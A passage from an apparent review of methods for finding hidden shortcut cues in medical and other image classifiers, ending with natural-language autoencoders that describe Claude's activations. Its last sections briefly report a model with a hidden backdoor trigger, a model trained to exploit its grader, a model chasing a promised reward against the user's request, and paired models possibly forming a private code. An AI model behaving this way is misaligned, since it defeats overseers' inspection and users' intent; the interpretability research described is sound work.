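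The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers could do this for JPEG settings by recompressing photographs. But nobody knows how to change the race signal in an X-ray without changing anything else, so researchers rely on indirect tests, the easiest of which is the weakest.

### Probing for the attribute

Gichoya and colleagues replaced the last layer of a disease-detection network with a linear probe, found that the probe could predict race, and warned that such networks might be using race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) asked whether the probe's result supports that warning.

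One network learned to detect 14 conditions from Stanford chest X-rays, and another learned the same task from Boston X-rays. A probe of the Stanford network recognised White, Asian and Black patients with AUCs of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.78. A probe of a network trained only on ImageNet photographs reached 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. Even a probe of an untrained network with random parameters reached 0.67 to 0.75.

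The X-rays contain information about race, and almost any processing preserves enough of it for a new last layer to predict race from it, so the probe's success doesn't mean that learning to detect disease taught the network to recognise race.

Whether the network uses information in its activations depends on its original last layer. Suppose the diagnosis depends only on the sum of two activations, a + b, while patients of different races differ in a − b. A probe can predict race from a − b, but changing a − b without changing a + b does not affect the diagnosis.

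A failed probe is more informative than a successful one. The network's last layer is also linear, so if race shifted the disease scores, a linear probe with enough training data should detect at least part of the shift. A successful probe mainly shows where the network could be using race and where that use is worth testing directly. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) argues this for tissue slides.

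Probes also predict privacy risks poorly. On Stanford X-rays, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found almost no relation between how strongly a network encoded a patient's age, race or sex and how vulnerable that patient was to leaks of private information.

### Comparing error rates

Comparing error rates across groups is a more direct test because it examines the network's answers, but the result depends on the measure. The AUC within a group measures how well the network ranks that group's sick patients above its healthy ones. But hospitals need yes-or-no answers, so they set a threshold on the score, usually the same one for everybody. If all the scores in one group are a little higher, its AUC stays the same, but more of its healthy patients get false alarms and fewer of its sick patients are missed.

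This pattern is common. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers by adding a simple classifier for each of 13 findings to each of nine existing encoders. No classifier's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either of the two hospitals that had recorded race, Stanford and Boston. But false alarm rates differed significantly for 107 of the classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

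In 60 of the 117 classifiers in Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the largest share of its findings missed, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before retraining a network, though they did not test this remedy.

The classifiers could have similar AUCs whether they use race or ignore it. By the log-odds formula from the two-hospital example, a classifier that uses race as an extra, independent cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of every patient in a group. This shifts the group's scores without reordering them, so it would produce the pattern that Lotfinia and colleagues found. A difference between the patients would also produce it, such as one group coming to hospital with more illnesses.

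The gap was about as large with a randomly initialised encoder as with the existing ones, so it does not depend on what an encoder has learned. This result is also inconclusive, because Glocker and colleagues could use a probe to predict race even from random features.

Careless comparisons can also create differences. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 classifiers had significantly different AUCs by race, although none did within either hospital. Most of the Asian patients came from Stanford and most of the Black patients from Boston, so the comparison by race was partly a comparison of hospitals.

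Treating several X-rays of one patient as independent evidence also causes errors. The researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. The difference in false alarms was still significant 52% of the time in a test that treated each image as independent, compared with the expected 5% in a test that resampled whole patients.

The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the groups are equal. In Boston, the median race gap in AUC was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant.

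If a model did worse on one group only because the disease was harder to see in that group, radiologists should do worse on it too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found consistently larger gaps between groups for the model than for board-certified radiologists. This suggests that the model contributes to the gaps, but it doesn't show whether the model uses race or has some other weakness.

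### Matching the groups

Racial groups in a hospital's records often differ in age and illness, and either can affect error rates. In Glocker and colleagues' Stanford data, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the other groups. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appeared in 33% of Black patients' X-rays and 41% of White patients' X-rays. In the Boston data, the figures were 16% and 27%.

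The researchers therefore kept the networks the same but built new test sets by drawing images from the old ones, with replacement, so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease. The table gives false positive rates at a threshold chosen to make the overall rate 20%. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an abnormal X-ray that the network classifies as normal, so a high rate means underdiagnosis.

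| Label and hospital | Black patients, original test | Black patients, matched test | White patients, original test | White patients, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, Stanford | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| No finding, Boston | 25% | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Stanford | 16% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston | 15% | 16% | 22% | 22% |

Matching removed most of the gap for "no finding", the label that earlier reports of underdiagnosis relied on, so differences in age and illness probably explain most of that gap. Much of the gap for pleural effusion remained. After matching, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients at Stanford.

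The published margins overstate the precision of the matched figures. Stanford's test set had 312 "no finding" X-rays from Black patients, enough to estimate a detection rate of 81% to within about four percentage points. The published interval after matching is 80% to 82%, but drawing with replacement repeats the same X-rays, and the copies add no information.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each network at the other hospital. The gaps hardly changed, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the gaps come from the make-up of the test patients rather than from the networks. But a shortcut that both networks learned would give the same result. Effusions were less common in Black patients at both hospitals, so both networks could have learned to give those patients lower scores.

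To look for such a shortcut, the researchers examined the directions along which the Stanford network's final activations varied most. The main direction separated sick patients from healthy ones but showed no visible pattern by race or sex. They then trained a second network to predict disease, race and sex together. It predicted race much better than the probe had, but it encoded the three mostly along separate directions and was no better at detecting disease. This is some evidence that race adds little to the diagnosis, but it could also mean that the original network already used all the race information useful for diagnosis.

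In the matched test set, the effusion scores of Black patients still differed from those of the other groups. Glocker and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that the networks use race, but that their visual checks could miss a weak dependence. That seems right, and the remaining difference in effusion scores is a reason to keep looking for one.

Matching can correct only for what a hospital has recorded, and it does not correct wrong diagnoses in the labels. *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024) warns that selecting patients by one attribute can unbalance others, such as the imaging device.

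### Changing how strongly a network encodes the attribute

A stronger test intervenes in the network. A mere correlation between encoding and unfairness, such as the one that Yang and colleagues found, can have other causes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a way to adjust the encoding and observe what happens to the errors. With age as the attribute, the procedure runs as follows:

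1. Train a network to detect a disease, and use a linear probe to measure how accurately its activations predict the patient's age.
2. Measure unfairness. Among sick patients, fit the line log-odds(positive answer) = α + β × age, and do the same among healthy patients. The average size of the two slopes β is 0 if neither error rate rises or falls with age. A value of 0.01 means that the odds of a positive answer change by about 10.5% per decade of age.
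3. Give the network a second output that predicts age from the same activations. Train both outputs together, so that each step changes the shared parameters in the direction −(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age), where ∇L is the gradient of each output's loss. A positive λ strengthens the encoding of age, a negative λ weakens it, and λ = 0 gives the original network.
4. Repeat this for 25 values of λ and five random starting points, which gives 125 networks. Measure the encoding and unfairness of each.
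5. Test whether unfairness rises with encoding across these networks. If it does, the test reports a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues first applied the test to networks that detect effusions. Patients with an effusion were three years older on average than those without. To check the method, they also removed selected training images, which widened the age difference to 11 years in one version of the training set and almost eliminated it in another. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding of age went with greater unfairness.

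| Disease and attribute | Training data | Correlation | Shortcut reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original, 3-year difference | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Biased, 11-year difference | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | Original, 19-year difference | 0.18 | No |

The three effusion results are good evidence that the method works, since the correlation grew with the bias the researchers had introduced. The same experiment also shows that encoding alone reveals little about the performance gap. Among networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, the gap averaged 1.6% per decade after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

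In detecting enlarged hearts, some networks that encoded race more weakly were fairer than the original network and just as accurate. This is the clearest sign so far that a chest X-ray network can use race. It is compatible with the findings of Glocker and colleagues, who concentrated on other labels and used a less direct test.

The acne network, part of a system for skin conditions, was much less likely to detect acne in older patients, but its unfairness did not change reliably with how strongly it encoded age. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. Acne might look different in older people, or the training set might contain too few older patients with acne.

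That negative result is less certain than it looks, because the acne correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusions. Significance depends on how many networks the experimenter trains, and with 200 networks, 0.18 would have been significant too. Brown and colleagues say the test detects whether a shortcut is present, not how much damage it does.

The test can also fail if λ changes the encoding only slightly, or if one group is too small to measure unfairness reliably. A strongly negative λ may remove signs of disease along with signs of age, so the errors could change because the network has become worse overall. To limit this problem, the researchers excluded networks with an AUC below 0.8.

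Experimenters can weaken the encoding in other ways, such as the image augmentation studied in *Drop the shortcuts*. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* compared blacking out everything outside the area around the lungs with cropping the image to that area. On X-rays from a new hospital, the race probe's AUC dropped from 0.623 to 0.566 with blacking out and to 0.593 with cropping. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between races was 0.078 originally, 0.079 with blacking out and 0.068 with cropping. If race encoding were the main cause of the gap, blacking out should have narrowed it most. But blacking out also made diagnosis worse, and a few preprocessing methods are too few to establish a trend.

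### A toolkit of tests that disagree

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combine more than 20 tests in one software package and evaluate 13 that need only a network's embeddings, the labels and the recorded attribute. They look for cases where

I(E; A | Y) > 0,

meaning that the embedding E still contains information about the attribute A among patients with the same label Y. This is a condition for encoding. Cajas and colleagues accept that a positive result does not prove that a model relies on the attribute or does harm.

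The package runs 13 yes-or-no tests and counts how many flag a cue. On 2,000 Stanford X-rays, across seven encoders, six to eight tests flagged sex and six or seven flagged race. These counts are inflated because three of the tests always flagged artificial data that contained no cue. Excluding those tests, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex and three or four flagged race.

Even the corrected counts may be too high. A fourth test, based on frequencies, always raised a false alarm on artificial embeddings of 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, produces embeddings of 768. If we exclude that test as well, only one of the remaining nine flags race in RAD-DINO's embeddings of the Boston X-rays. This doesn't prove that the signal is absent, because false alarm rates on artificial data may not carry over to real embeddings.

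The remaining test looks for clusters of similar embeddings. It flagged both sex and race on all seven encoders at Stanford, while the linear probe flagged sex on six and race on none. Cajas and colleagues infer that the encoders represent race in a more diffuse, non-linear way, and warn that an auditor who used only a linear probe would wrongly clear them.

This explanation is doubtful because a linear probe of RAD-DINO in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* recovered race from Stanford X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The results more likely disagree because the package reports a moderately successful probe as a "no". Its thresholds do hide some differences, since age and race received the same 13 answers on every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the thresholds.

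On photographs of celebrities, the two tests disagreed in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for known links between being male and three other labels, such as blond hair. The probe flagged all three links, and the clustering test flagged none.

Requiring agreement among tests reduces false alarms but makes the package less sensitive. In the artificial data, a rule that at least seven of 12 tests must agree never raised a false alarm but missed the weakest cue every time. Only five of 13 tests flagged race in the Boston X-rays, so a similar rule would miss it too.

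### When the attribute also causes the disease

All these tests are hardest to interpret when the attribute affects the risk of disease. Brown and colleagues treat race as a social category that has no direct effect on whether someone has an enlarged heart, so any dependence on it is suspect. Age is different because many diseases are more common in older people.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and half are young, and 30% of the old and 10% of the young have a disease. A shadow on the X-ray gives a score that averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both age groups. The table compares the best classifier that ignores age with the best one that uses it. Both label a patient sick when the probability of disease is above 50%.

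| | Ignores age | Uses age |
|---|---|---|
| Sick old patients detected | 62% | 72% |
| Sick young patients detected | 62% | 46% |
| False alarms among healthy old patients | 5% | 8% |
| False alarms among healthy young patients | 5% | 2% |
| Overall accuracy | 88.8% | 89.6% |

The classifier that uses age gives each patient the correct probability of disease given the shadow and their age, but it misses more than half of the sick young patients. Its AUC is 0.92 in both age groups, the same as for the classifier that ignores age. Matching the two groups on disease prevalence would not close the gap in detection rates, because these rates are calculated only from sick patients.

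In shortcut testing, the gap would shrink as the encoding of age weakens. Whether this makes age a shortcut depends on the definition. Brown and colleagues count the effect of an attribute as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they let the user decide what is considerable. Here, using age raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points and lowers detection among the young by 16 points. If the intended feature is the disease itself, any reliance on age is a shortcut, even when it helps.

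The answer also depends on where people use the classifier next. At a second hospital where 20% of each age group has the disease, the classifier that uses age would be right for 88.0% of patients, and the one that ignores age for 88.8%. Tests at the first hospital cannot reveal this loss, because age predicts the disease among the patients there.

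## Finding a cue that nobody suspected and putting it into words

Shortcut testing, matching and comparisons of error rates all need a recorded attribute, such as age or scanner model. If nobody suspects the cue, investigators have no such attribute to test and have to start from the network or its images. Some methods show where the cue lies in an image, others show what changes as the cue gets stronger, and a few are designed to describe it in words.

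### Why heat maps fall short

Heat maps are the usual first step. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to how much the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Heat maps have a good reputation partly because of cases like the wolf classifier, where they marked the snow.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether post hoc explanations work when the user does not know what to look for. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, and gave the images of one stage a planted cue, which was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other stages. They counted the network as relying on the cue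 if more than 85% of these images moved to the stage with the planted cue. In clean networks the share had to be below 10%.

They then used a measure of visual similarity to compare each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the cue. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table covers four ways of making the heat map.

| Cue and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
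|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, network uses it | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, network ignores it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, network uses it | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the network used it, but they also marked it when the network ignored it. When the same team classified dog breeds, the plain gradient map actually matched the tag better for the clean network (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). So a highlighted tag is weak evidence of use. The blur, which is the nearest of the three to a cue that people would overlook, hardly registered. (An appendix table gives much higher values for blur under a differently named measure, without explaining the difference, so the size of this failure is less certain than its direction.)

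An engineer who does not know about the tag may also be looking at X-rays without one. On such images, maps from networks with and without the shortcut had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone. The results for the first three methods do not support so strong a conclusion, since 0.35 is weak similarity on the paper's own scale and the maps evidently differed. But the engineer has no network without the shortcut for comparison, and would not learn from a different-looking map that the tag was the problem.

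Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. In *concept activation*, the user collects pictures that share a property, finds the corresponding direction in the network's activations, and measures how the network's answer changes along that direction. This revealed the tag and the stripes if somebody thought to test for them, but it missed the blur even when somebody tested for it. Tests of legitimate concepts, such as particular bones, showed no sign that anything was wrong. The other method ranks the training images by their influence on an answer. It helps only if the user picks a test image containing the cue and notices that the top-ranked images contain it too.

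Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who saw only the predictions of a network with a planted shortcut gave it a median rating of 4. Those who saw explanations but had no warning about planted cues gave it a median of 3, which suggests some doubt but not outright rejection. When the explanation was a ranking of training images, clean networks also got a 3, so the ratings didn't separate them from networks with a shortcut. The median fell to 2 only among people who saw concept scores and had been told which cues to worry about.

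Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) got a more hopeful result on chest X-rays in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They planted three kinds of artificial cue and compared five methods for explaining a trained network with one network designed to explain itself. The self-explaining network and SHAP did best, and both reliably identified the faulty behaviour. SHAP estimates how much each part of an image contributes by hiding many combinations of parts. However, the experimenters knew which cues they had planted and could score each explanation against them, so their task was closer to the easier half of Adebayo's experiment than to that of an engineer who has no particular cue in mind.

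The failure may lie partly with the human reader. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations provide for distinguishing networks with a planted cue from networks without one, whether or not people notice the difference. It reports that explanations often contain substantial information about the network's dependence on the cue, but in a form that people frequently cannot perceive. If so, software might detect that two networks differ, but somebody would still have to work out what the difference is.

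### Removing one patch at a time

Cues can be located more cleanly in a vision transformer because it processes an image as a list of patches. An experimenter can drop a patch from the list, whereas blacking it out would add a black square to which the network might respond. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) drop each of an image's 196 patches in turn. They measure a patch's influence by how much the network's confidence in the correct class falls without it. They then divide the largest influence outside the human annotators' box around the object by the largest influence inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box.

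Across 26,317 ImageNet photographs that three transformers all classified correctly, the ratio averaged 0.64 for a network trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, a self-supervised network with the same architecture, so the training method affects the ratio. The label-trained network's averages were highest for space bars (4.99), ice-hockey pucks (3.84) and ping-pong balls (3.35). Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring images and found watermarks, athletes standing near the ball, and boxes that did not fit the object.

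Some of the high ratios for small objects could arise simply because more patches lie outside the box than inside it. If the box covers two patches, the maximum outside is the largest of 194 values and the maximum inside is the larger of only two, so the outside maximum is likely to be higher by chance. The method could also miss a cue that is spread across the whole image, like the race signal in X-rays. It would not flag a compression trace, which is present in every patch, or a shortcut on the object itself, such as the texture of its surface. In breast X-rays, the team's maps showed that some predictions depended on fatty chest tissue outside the breast. This is a useful warning, but a radiologist would still have to work out what about that tissue mattered.

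### Pictures that exaggerate what moves the answer

A *counterfactual image* is a copy of an image, altered as little as possible to change the model's answer. Comparing it with the original may show what kind of difference matters as well as where it is. Searching directly over pixels does not work, because the smallest change that flips the answer is usually an adversarial perturbation that nobody can see. Researchers therefore restrict the search to images that a generator can produce.

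Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, build the generator around the classifier. Their method, StylEx, has four main steps:

1. Train a generator to rebuild each image from a list of numbers. Penalise it if the rebuilt image looks different from the original, and also if the classifier gives the two images different probabilities. The second penalty forces the generator to keep details that matter to the classifier.
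2. Change one number at a time, over many images, and record how far the classifier's answer moves.
3. Keep the few numbers with the largest effects.
4. Show people the same picture with one of these numbers turned down and turned up, and ask what changes.

The third step matters because a single counterfactual may change an animal's ears, eyes and fur together, so the viewer can't tell which change affected the answer. Turning a number past the point where the answer flips also exaggerates the difference, which may help people see cues that are otherwise slightly too faint. Lang and colleagues ran studies to check that people could interpret the resulting attributes.

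In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang and other colleagues applied the method to eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. A panel with expertise in several fields examined the attributes. Some were signs that doctors already knew, some probably reflected circumstances other than the patient's physiology, and some were plausible but new. The panel proposed explanations, which then needed testing.

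In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from lesions that resemble it. They generated altered versions of photographs for the classifiers, and dermatologists described the medically meaningful differences between the versions. The classifiers relied on pigment patterns within the lesion, which dermatologists also use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. Colour balance can depend on lighting and the camera. It affects every pixel, so a heat map would have been a poor way to find it, but the dermatologists could describe it in ordinary words once they saw the altered versions.

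Attri-Net, the self-explaining network in Sun's comparison, has counterfactuals built in. For each disease, it works out what would have to change in an X-ray to change the diagnosis, and it also has a typical picture of that change for the whole class. *Attri-Net* (2024) tests this on X-rays in which the experimenters had added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of patients with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the class picture for enlarged hearts and faintly visible in the one for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although nobody had added it to that class. The researchers attribute this to the two conditions often occurring together. The method thus revealed a dependence its users had not planned, but readable text is about the easiest kind of cue to recognise.

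Image generators can also reveal a cue by including it in an image without being prompted to. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) uses synthetic X-rays to show what a model associates with a disease. These images can contain catheters and other traces of treatment as well as the disease itself. Three radiologists then recorded how often such traces appeared in the original X-rays. This check establishes that the association exists in the data, but testing whether a diagnostic network uses the catheter would require removing it from an image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

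All these methods depend on what the generator can draw. If it smooths away sensor noise, no counterfactual will show a cue made of sensor noise. The second penalty in StylEx should reduce this problem, but the generator could satisfy it with changes that are as hard to see as the original cue. A generator also learns which properties occur together. If men's retinas tend to have both more vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, making an image "more male" may change both, even if the classifier uses only one. People may also misdescribe the change. Most of the differences that Delavari and colleagues listed after studying altered retinal images and heat maps did not hold up on new photographs.

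### Sentences that separate two sets of images

Another approach starts with two sets of images and searches for a description that is true of one set more often than the other. For example, an investigator could compare the wolf pictures that a classifier labels correctly with those it mistakes for huskies. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisDiff, a system that automates this search. One model captions a sample of pictures from both sets, and a language model uses the captions to propose differences, such as "animals standing in snow". CLIP then scores how well each proposed phrase matches each picture, and the system ranks the phrases by how well their scores separate the two sets.

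Suppose, with invented figures, that the phrase "animals standing in snow" has an AUC of 0.91 and "animals facing left" has one of 0.52. The system would put the first at the top of the list and drop the second. The second stage is valuable because language models readily generate differences that sound right, and this stage tests each one against the images. Dunlap and colleagues tested the system on 187 pairs of image sets for which they already had a correct description of the difference.

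The scoring resembles the test with a naive reader, except that CLIP is the reader. Both stages, however, favour cues that people already write about. Captions mention animals, places and activities but rarely slight over-sharpening, and the language model cannot propose a difference that no caption contains. Ramos and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings carry compression traces, but the words "saved at low JPEG quality" may not align with those traces. If no phrase adequately describes the real difference, the system will still return a list, with the phrase that correlates best with that difference at the top.

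A true description may also be irrelevant to the classifier. Images that a network gets wrong could be darker on average only because people photograph the difficult animals at dusk. To find out whether the network relies on brightness, someone has to change the brightness of the images and check whether the network's predictions change.

### Teaching the difference without a sentence

People can learn to sort by a cue that they cannot describe, so a method can be useful without putting the cue into words. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. It uses a generative model to edit a picture from one category until it looks as though it belongs to another, while preserving the original's individual features, and shows the learner both versions. Ordinary pictures of two butterfly species also differ in pose, wear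 and lighting, so the learner has to work out which differences matter. In an edited pair, pose, wear and lighting mostly stay the same.

Chiquier and colleagues applied the system to six domains, including butterflies, medical images and simulated black holes, and report that it works with few training images and without matched pairs. In their studies, people learned to distinguish similar categories significantly better from the edited pairs than from conventional teaching material. Delavari and colleagues, by comparison, trained people on retinal photographs using a written list of differences as well as practice.

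This is the most promising of the methods for tacit cues, and perhaps for some unwieldy ones, but it is less useful to an overseer than it looks. The edits show how the generative model distinguishes two categories, and a particular classifier may rely on something else. The investigator could address this by using the classifier's own labels, such as "sick" and "healthy", as the categories. But a person who learns to imitate the classifier this way still may not know whether the difference comes from the disease or the scanner. A learner who can say "the sick ones have a wider shadow here" can ask a lung specialist about it, while one who can only sort the images would have to test the skill on patients from another scanner, as an engineer would test the network.

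### Looking for concepts inside the network

Investigators can also take apart the network's internal activations instead of starting from images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) does this for vision transformers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations at each layer as a list of 6,144 features and uses them to reproduce the calculations of that layer and later ones. Only about 35 features in each list are allowed to be active at once, so each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing. People identify it by looking at the images that activate the feature most.

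Every feature adds something to the network's running calculation, and later features read from it. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

ŵ(s → t) = P(s and t both active) × w(s → t),

where w measures how closely what s writes matches what t reads. The first factor removes pairs that would interact strongly but almost never occur together. Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph of features and connections a *concept circuit*.

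To test whether the circuit describes the network, they replaced the ten most strongly connected features for a class with their average values. Across 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP's accuracy dropped from 0.60 to 0.22. Replacing random features left it at 0.66, and choosing the features by w alone left it at 0.48. The effect was much smaller for DINO, where accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

To find shortcuts automatically, the method looks for features that connect strongly to a class but are seldom active in pictures of it. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, it found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both match earlier findings by Neuhaus and colleagues, whose inspectors had to search through visualisations by hand. Switching off background features improved the network's accuracy on water birds photographed on land.

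The search rule cannot distinguish an intended feature from a shortcut that works for nearly every training image, which is the kind a network is most likely to learn. Chen and colleagues label a feature "causal" if it is strongly connected to the class and common in the class's pictures. The scanner trace in the two-hospital example agrees with the label for 95% of patients, so the rule would classify it as part of the disease. Bird feeders stood out because they are strong cues that appear in only a minority of hummingbird pictures.

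Even when a method finds features automatically, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting them requires human inspection. A feature that responds to graffiti is easy to name from the images that activate it most. For a feature that responds to a compression setting, those images might show boats, cakes and dogs with nothing visible in common, and an inspector would probably discard it as noise. If unnamed features are kept, researchers could still switch this one off and measure how many answers change, so the method can be useful even for cues that nobody can describe.

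The list may also be incomplete. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the features found by related tools depend on the tools' training data. In one language-model study, a feature for refusing requests, identified in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Similarly, a dictionary of features built from ImageNet could lack a feature for a pattern found only in X-rays.

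### Passing activations through text

A *natural-language autoencoder* is meant to remove the inspector's guesswork by making the description part of the calculation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these for Anthropic's Claude language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They did not test image classifiers, so their work is relevant to visual cues only by analogy.

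The system uses two copies of the language model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation h, a long list of numbers taken from one layer at one point in a text, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards both for a small error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

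FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The two copies first practise on summaries of ordinary text, which brings them to 0.3 or 0.4. After full training they reach 0.6 to 0.8.

One investigation used the method to find an unsuspected cue. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the message reached the word "vodka", an obvious suspect, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian answer. The investigators began to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples. They did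 not have to guess in advance that the model was inferring the user's native language.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, a verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims were more likely to be true if they concerned the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

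### What happens to a cue that has no words

A system that must pass everything through text can do three things with such a cue, and none of them helps the reader.

A description of a network's activations can leave the cue out. Suppose a scanner trace accounts for 0.5% of the variation in an image network's activations. Omitting it from the description would lower the fraction of variation explained by at most 0.005, which is small compared with the 0.2 to 0.4 that the language-model systems already fail to reconstruct. Yet the network's last layer could depend heavily on that 0.5%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this worry and call such information "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which may be unable to state the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

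It can also substitute the closest available words. If most images from one scanner come from very sick patients, text about a "serious, clinical-looking image" might help the reconstructor a little, but a reader would think it described the patients.

The third possibility is that the two copies, which train together, settle on a private code in which a meaningless turn of phrase stands for the trace. A sentence could hold such a code, since FaceNet's whole code for a face takes up no more space than that. In early runs without the practice on summaries, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction got better, which is direct evidence that text can carry information without describing anything. The researchers checked the finished systems for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction became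 only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning, but the slight loss could still include a cue worth 0.005.

The choice of layer also affects what the descriptions mention. In one test, researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in its own grading system. Descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned the grading system, while those from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the model's particular biases but not the grading system behind them. The absence of a cue from a description is therefore poor evidence that the network does not encode it.

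### Catching a wrong but plausible description

Every method above can produce a description that sounds right but is false. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should meet scientific standards, which means it must be falsifiable, hold up when other researchers repeat the work, and predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

They illustrate the difficulty with a translation model and an imaginary data set in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and a neuron that responds to "man" would behave identically, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. An investigator needs a sentence about a man who is not a doctor, or a doctor who is not a man. Similarly, suppose dermatologists compare altered photographs and conclude that a classifier responds to pinker skin around a mole. The generator might have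 shifted the colour balance of the whole photograph, which also makes the skin pinker. Both descriptions fit every pair. To separate them, someone could recolour only the skin in one set of copies and only the ruler beside the mole in another, and see which change affects the classifier's output.

Such edits need a comparison, because almost any change to an image may disturb a network. In their COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped random patches as well as the markers they suspected. The language-model researchers made a similar comparison with text. A system prompt had told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then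 gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random change. In another case, they replaced a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse, and the edit worked only about half the time.

A successful edit is good evidence that the description captures something the model uses, but the edit can still be too broad. Lee and colleagues point out that intervening on one internal feature often affects several behaviours, that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several different features may appear to control the same answer. Sharpening a photograph, for example, alters both the edges of objects and the traces of compression. If the answer changes, the network could be relying on either.

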